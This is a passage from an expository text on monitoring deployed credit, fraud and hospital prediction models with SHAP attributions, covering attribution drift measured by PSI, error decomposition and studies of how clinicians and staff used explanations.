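Validation would probably have exposed the biased pneumonia model more reliably than the heat maps did. A hospital could compare the predictions for patients over 80 with their eventual diagnoses, and would find far too many false alarms. But validation can also mislead, as it did when the developers of Epic's first sepsis model dated the onset of sepsis by when doctors responded to it. Even from a sound validation study, a doctor learns only how often the model is wrong about patients like hers. She still has to decide whether it is wrong about this one, and the experiments give her little reason to expect a heat map to settle the question.

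The argument is weaker for people who see many explanations. A doctor looking at one X-ray might overlook a bright patch over the bones, but a member of a hospital safety team who saw the same patch on 50 X-rays of patients over 80 would be much less likely to. The experiments with clinicians did not test the task of reviewing many explanations together.

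## Explanations in daily use and in model monitoring

A hospital safety team or a bank's validators can study thousands of explanations together to look for attribution drift, a change over time in the feature attributions of a model in use. Finding drift might help them detect a problem before they know whether the predictions have become less accurate. There is less evidence about how staff use explanations daily, and most of it comes from interviews.

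### Measuring attribution drift

A bank that monitors its credit model this way stores the attributions for every application the model scores. It compares each feature's attributions in a reference window, such as the first three months after launch, with those in a recent window, such as the past month. It then investigates the features whose attributions have changed.

Credit-risk teams often measure such changes with the population stability index (PSI). They sort the values into bands and compare each band's share of cases in the reference window, $p_b$, with its share in the recent window, $q_b$:

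$$\text{PSI}=\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

Suppose in the reference window, an applicant's level of card use lowers the predicted risk by 5 percentage points for 50% of applicants, makes no difference for 30% and raises it by 5 points for 20%. In the recent window, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Effect of card use on the predicted risk | Reference window | Recent window | Contribution to the PSI |
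|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 5 points | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| None | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Raises it by 5 points | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 a large change, so 0.24 would be worth investigating. The index does not identify the cause. The bank may have advertised to people with more card debt, or a credit bureau may have changed how it reports card limits. Someone may also have updated the background sample in the SHAP software, which would change the attributions even if the applicants and the model stayed the same.

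Averaging the size of the attribution while ignoring its sign would have hidden this change. That average is 3.5 points in both windows, because card use moves the risk by 5 points for 70% of applicants in each, even though it now raises the risk for twice as many people.

The PSI can also be high when nothing has changed, especially when the windows contain few cases. With ten bands and only 100 applications in each window, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. Someone monitoring a small group, such as confirmed frauds, therefore needs fewer bands or a longer window.

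### What attributions add to inputs and scores

Attributions are most useful for monitoring a model when outcomes arrive late. A lender predicting default within two years has to wait two years for complete results on today's applicants, but it can calculate their attributions today. Guidance from the Federal Reserve and other US agencies does not prescribe a method for this monitoring.

The lender also has today's inputs and scores and could monitor those instead. One advantage of attributions is that they reflect how much the model uses each feature. If a feature changes greatly among applicants without affecting the model's scores, its attributions stay close to zero and the monitor can ignore it.

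Attributions can also reveal a change in how features occur together. In the toy credit model, high card use adds 10 points of risk alone but 17.5 points when the applicant also has a missed payment, measured against someone with neither. Imagine that all applicants have long credit histories and that the mix changes as follows:

| Applicants | Reference window | Recent window | Attribution of card use |
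|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| High card use only | 0% | 25% | 10 points |
| Missed payment only | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| Both | 50% | 25% | 17.5 points |

In both windows, half of the applicants have high card use and half have a missed payment. A monitor who checks each input separately would see no change. But the attributions change, because half of the applicants with high card use now get 10 points instead of 17.5.

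*Explanation Shift* (2023) reports a similar result from simulated data. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model to predict the product of two features, then compared 50,000 old records with 50,000 new ones in which the relationship between the features had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected a change in the SHAP values but not in either feature alone.

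Checking inputs one by one is a weak alternative, though. In the toy example, the average predicted risk falls from 30% to about 26%, so a monitor could notice the change from the scores alone. The monitor could also test the inputs jointly. *FMMO* (2026) uses a drift detector that compresses each record into a few combined measurements and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction gets worse if features no longer occur together in the usual way. The paper runs this detector alongside Tree SHAP and adds a simpler model of the whole system, because averaged local attributions can hide interactions.

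For a scorecard, attributions add hardly anything. Each feature's attribution is its points minus a fixed baseline, so it changes only when applicants' points for that feature change, and the lender can monitor those points directly.

### False alarms and missed failures

Attributions can change substantially even when a model remains as accurate as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two features plus random noise, and the model correctly adds the two features. At first, one feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. Later they exchange ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution between 1 and 3 and are just as accurate. The attributions of both features have changed completely, but someone who investigated the change would find nothing to repair in the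 model.

With a boosted-tree model, the same alarm would be justified. Trees cannot extend a trend beyond the values in their training data, so the model would treat every new value of either feature as about 1, which was the highest training value of the first feature and the lowest of the second. It would predict about 2 for nearly every case, although the true outcomes still ranged from about 1 to 3. The person monitoring the model therefore has to know what kind of model it is before she can dismiss the alarm.

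The same work points out that two different predictions from one model must differ in at least one attribution, because each prediction's attributions add up to the gap between that prediction and the baseline. Comparing all the attributions together should therefore reveal any change in the scores, but a model can also fail without its scores changing.

Suppose a recession raises the true risk of applicants with a missed payment from 25% to 40%. If the same kinds of people continue to apply, the model gives them the same scores for the same reasons. Attribution drift stays near zero while the bank's losses grow. Researchers call such a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes "concept drift". Attributions depend only on the model, its inputs and the chosen baseline, so they cannot reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. To detect this drift, the bank has to wait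 for outcomes or look for early ones, such as first missed payments.

### Faults in two hospital models

When outcomes are available, a monitor can explain a model's errors instead of its predictions. Lundberg and colleagues proposed this in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019; journal version 2020). Their method uses Shapley values to divide each prediction's squared error among the features. A feature gets a negative value if it reduced the error and a positive value if it increased it.

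The method was tested on a model that predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room. In a hypothetical case, the model predicts 90 minutes from its other inputs and 115 once the room number is added. If the procedure takes 120 minutes, the room number reduces the squared error from 900 to 25. If someone has mislabelled the room and the procedure takes 60 minutes, the room number increases the squared error from 900 to 3,025.

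The data covered about 147,000 procedures between 2012 and 2016, with 2,185 features. The researchers trained the model on the first year and simulated its use over the next three. They planted one fault and used the monitoring plots to find two others.

| Feature | What changed in the plot | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operating room 6 | It began to increase the error two-thirds of the way through the data | The researchers had swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 |
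| General anaesthesia | The error rose sharply for a short time | A broken link in one hospital's record system left the type of anaesthesia blank |
| Atrial fibrillation ablation, a procedure for an irregular heartbeat | It gradually went from reducing the error to increasing it | New catheters and staffing changes had shortened the procedure |

Few procedures took place in the swapped rooms, so the swap did not show up in the model's overall error. If the rooms were equally busy, it would not have shown up in how often each room appeared in the data either. The ablation case was concept drift, because the same procedure now took less time, and ordinary attributions would probably not have shown it.

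This is good evidence that breaking down errors can reveal faults that an overall average hides. But the researchers did not compare the plots with a simpler breakdown, such as the average error for each room and each common procedure. A hospital could calculate those averages, and they might well have exposed both the swap and the change in ablations. With 2,185 features, some plots will also show spikes by chance, so a weaker trend would need more caution. Chance cannot explain the ablation result, which had a P-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ and would remain highly significant after a correction for 2,185 tests.

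A hospital learns on the same day how long a procedure took, whereas a lender would have to wait months to break down its errors. Emergency departments also learn outcomes quickly. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied a boosted-tree model that predicts at triage, the first assessment, whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. They trained it on 40,309 visits to Southampton General Hospital from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its area under the curve was 0.856 on later pre-pandemic visits and 0.826 on 4,726 visits during the pandemic.

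To track the explanations, they calculated each feature's share of the total size of a patient's SHAP values and averaged these shares every week. Using shares prevented the general rise in admission rates from making every feature seem more important. The patient's breathing rate and means of arrival gained importance during the pandemic, while the recorded complaint lost some.

These changes reflected the hospital's procedures as well as its patients. Staff measured vital signs more often, and fewer people with minor injuries walked in. At first, the record system had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". A safety team that saw the complaint become less important to the model's predictions would have had a reason to look for this gap in the records.

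The shares also moved in early March 2020, before the weekly accuracy figures had fallen by more than their margin of error. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that such movements could prompt a hospital to retrain a model before its performance drops. But breathing rate also gained importance in December 2019, perhaps because of influenza, when the model's accuracy was stable and retraining would have been unnecessary. The pandemic is also an easy test, because hospitals knew without SHAP values that their patients had changed.

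Anyone monitoring the model could also have misjudged the pandemic's effect from its performance figures. The model's average precision, which summarises the share of predicted admissions that are correct across different thresholds, rose because more patients needed admission. But at a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, the false-alarm rate rose among patients who went home. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot formally detect concept drift. In 2026, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reported that there was still little research on how drift affects models of this kind.

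### Monitoring credit and fraud models

A credit study from September 2026 shows that a model's explanations can stay stable while its applicants change. *CredWise* (2026) ranked a model's features by their overall SHAP importance in 2017 and 2018. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.9959, and nine of the top ten features were the same. But in 2018 the population stability index (PSI), which measures how much a variable's distribution has shifted, was 0.33 for borrowers' use of their revolving credit and 0.15 for interest rates.

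These findings are compatible because the ranking compares two years that both came after training, while the PSI compares later applicants with those in the training data. Much of the shift could have happened before 2017. A ranking by average importance can also stay the same when attributions change direction for many people, as in the worked example. *CredWise* cautions that the stable rankings do not guarantee future stability and that the PSI does not prove the model got worse. The case gives a bank good reason to store full distributions of attributions and compare them with those from the training period, instead of relying on a ranking.

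Retraining a model also makes it harder to tell why its explanations change. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) addresses this with two versions of the same audit. In one, the researchers train a fraud model on three months of payments and leave it unchanged, so any later change in its SHAP values must come from the payments. In the other, they retrain the model every month, so a change can come from the payments or the new model. A bank that regularly retrains its model could keep an old copy running alongside it to tell these causes apart.

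The audit covers 21 months and compares each month's attributions with the previous month's and the first month's. If a feature's share of importance rises from 10% to 30% in steps of one percentage point a month, no monthly change looks unusual, but the gap from the first month becomes obvious.

The researchers also examine confirmed frauds and the highest-scoring 1% of payments separately. Fraud is so rare that an average over all payments mostly describes legitimate ones. A bank has to wait for investigations or complaints to confirm frauds, but it can study the highest-scoring payments immediately.

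### What staff did with explanations

A hospital scheduling system in Taiwan provides one of the few counts of how often staff looked at explanations. Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, followed 156 nurses in eight departments during 2023. For the first six months, managers made the schedules by hand. For the next six, a random forest predicted how much work each nurse could take on, and a separate program used the predictions to assign shifts. Nurses had an hour of training and could view SHAP explanations.

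By the third month, 148 nurses had adopted the system, but only 82 regularly viewed explanations, which the study defines as at least once per scheduling cycle. In a survey, 122 nurses said that the explanations helped them understand their shifts. At least 40 of those 122 therefore did not view explanations regularly, so the survey alone would have suggested much wider use. These nurses may have learned enough from one or two explanations, or answered out of goodwill towards a system they liked.

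Nurses who viewed explanations more often were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46. Shia and colleagues recognise that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them. The nurses also received new schedules along with the explanations, and the reported error rate fell from 18.3% to 4.8%. No group received the new schedules without explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations contributed to satisfaction or adoption.

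The researchers did not test whether nurses understood the explanations, which were easy to misread. The SHAP values explained only the random forest's estimate of a nurse's capacity. The scheduling program then balanced that estimate against staffing requirements, rest periods and everyone else's preferences. A nurse might work on Saturday night because nobody else with the right skills was available, but her SHAP values would still list her own fatigue and experience. The explanations left out information about colleagues to protect privacy, so they could not have revealed this reason.

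One manager told the researchers that complaints had fallen, and added, "When someone questions an assignment, I can show them the SHAP explanation." This may have settled disputes fairly. But the explanation left out most of the scheduling decision, so it could also have persuaded a nurse to drop a valid complaint. To find out which happened, a hospital would have to review some disputed shifts and check whether the assignments were justified.

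An earlier case at a Dutch insurer gives more reason for concern. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) describe two dashboards they designed for the Achmea team that investigates sick-leave insurance fraud. The fraud model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each. Achmea trained it on about 40,000 policies, only 129 of which were labelled as fraud. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of the honest policies, the roughly 400 false alarms would be three times the number of known frauds, so investigators would need explanations that help them clear people as well as accuse them.

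One dashboard listed each feature's contribution to the score and plotted how the score would change with the feature's value. The other showed if-then rules that approximated the model for similar policies, and how well those rules matched the model. The researchers showed the results to five fraud experts, who preferred the rules and said the dashboards would speed up their work. The study reports no measured times to support this.

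The three explanation methods in the dashboards ranked different features as most important. Later tests on credit models found similar disagreements, but in this study the researchers could watch how staff reacted. Neither the fraud experts nor the company's data scientists questioned the explanations, "even when provoked". The experts also mistook the listed features for causes of fraud. Collaris and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

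Five experts' reactions to a demonstration are weak evidence of how they would conduct later investigations. But the analysts at the online retailer noticed that placebo explanations were poor when they used them on real payments. Still, the Achmea case shows that a company cannot assume its staff will report conflicting explanations, so it has to compare the methods itself before showing staff the results.

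The dashboards exposed a fault in Achmea's data, which sometimes used a number such as 9999 for a missing value. This could produce a rule that applied when an illness had lasted less than 50 years, which in practice only meant that someone had recorded its length. An investigator could easily dismiss such a rule as odd, but someone monitoring the model would recognise that it was using gaps in the records.

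### What clinicians and firms said

Clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis alert said they had little interest in its stars, but the interviews did not measure how often they looked at the stars while treating patients.

More recent interviews in Australia suggest a reason for this indifference. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in intensive care. The participants expected explanations to help most when the tool was unfamiliar, the patient complicated or the staff inexperienced. The researchers conclude that explanations matter less once clinicians have seen a system perform well. TREWS users had that experience, although differences between the hospitals could also explain their views.

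The Australian participants then saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger a warning. For one patient, two methods gave different explanations of the same correct prediction. The main factor in one explanation matched the vital sign that later triggered the warning, while none of the factors in the other did. For a second patient, both explanations included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. These conflicts generally did not worry the participants as long as the prediction was accurate, and they said they would examine the patient anyway.

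That is a sensible response to a correct alert, but clinicians do not know which alerts are correct. Every prediction in the study was right, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether a conflict would help someone notice a false alarm. The researchers also judged explanations partly by whether they included the vital sign that triggered the warning. This tests plausibility, so the explanation that seemed wrong could have been the faithful one.

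Clinicians also tend to prefer explanations that match what they already think. Twelve of the 14 Australians linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports similar comments from 15 German cardiovascular staff, mostly cardiologists. The researchers showed each person three explanations of one patient's risk of worsening heart failure: a SHAP chart, tabulated counterfactuals and an Anchors rule. The table gives the average preference and the number of people who made each kind of comment.

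| | SHAP chart | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, where 1 is best | 1.26 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| Said it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Were unsure what some of it meant | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Made positive comments about trust | 11 | 12 | 7 |

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and many praised its colours and quick overview. But nearly half were unsure about some part of it, and one cardiologist said he did not know what a SHAP value was. Another liked that the chart put NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top, because he would have guessed the same. Participants may therefore have preferred SHAP as much for its layout and its agreement with their expectations as for what it showed about the model.

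Some participants also said they would use the explanations to help choose treatment. One would have considered the SHAP chart when adjusting medication and investigating anaemia. But even if a low haemoglobin value raises the predicted risk, treating the anaemia may not lower the patient's real risk. Six people commented positively on using counterfactuals for treatment decisions, which carries the same danger, because changing a blood value in the software does not test the effect of a drug. Haas and colleagues warn that clinicians should not treat the counterfactuals as validated recommendations.

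The researchers trained this prototype on only 173 observations and say it is unsuitable for real use. Nobody used it for patient care. All participants saw the same patient case, after two cardiologists had checked that the case and explanations were plausible. The interviews are useful for designing a screen, for example by adding the normal ranges and changes over time that participants requested, but they cannot show which explanation would lead to better treatment.

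Clinicians at an online psychiatry clinic in Denmark placed clearer limits on their trust. Kelly and colleagues had them use invented patient records to try a tool that suggests one of four treatments. The clinicians liked that the tool showed its uncertainty and the features for and against each suggestion. However, they would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and wanted regular evaluation results. A hospital safety team that already checks a model's performance could give clinicians those results with little extra work.

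The 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that many UK financial firms only partly understand the AI they buy. A bank can calculate SHAP values for a purchased model by sending it altered records, without knowing how it works inside. But if those values suddenly move, the bank needs to know whether the supplier has changed the model or how it prepares the data. Otherwise, monitoring staff could spend weeks looking for a change in the bank's customers when the supplier caused the shift.
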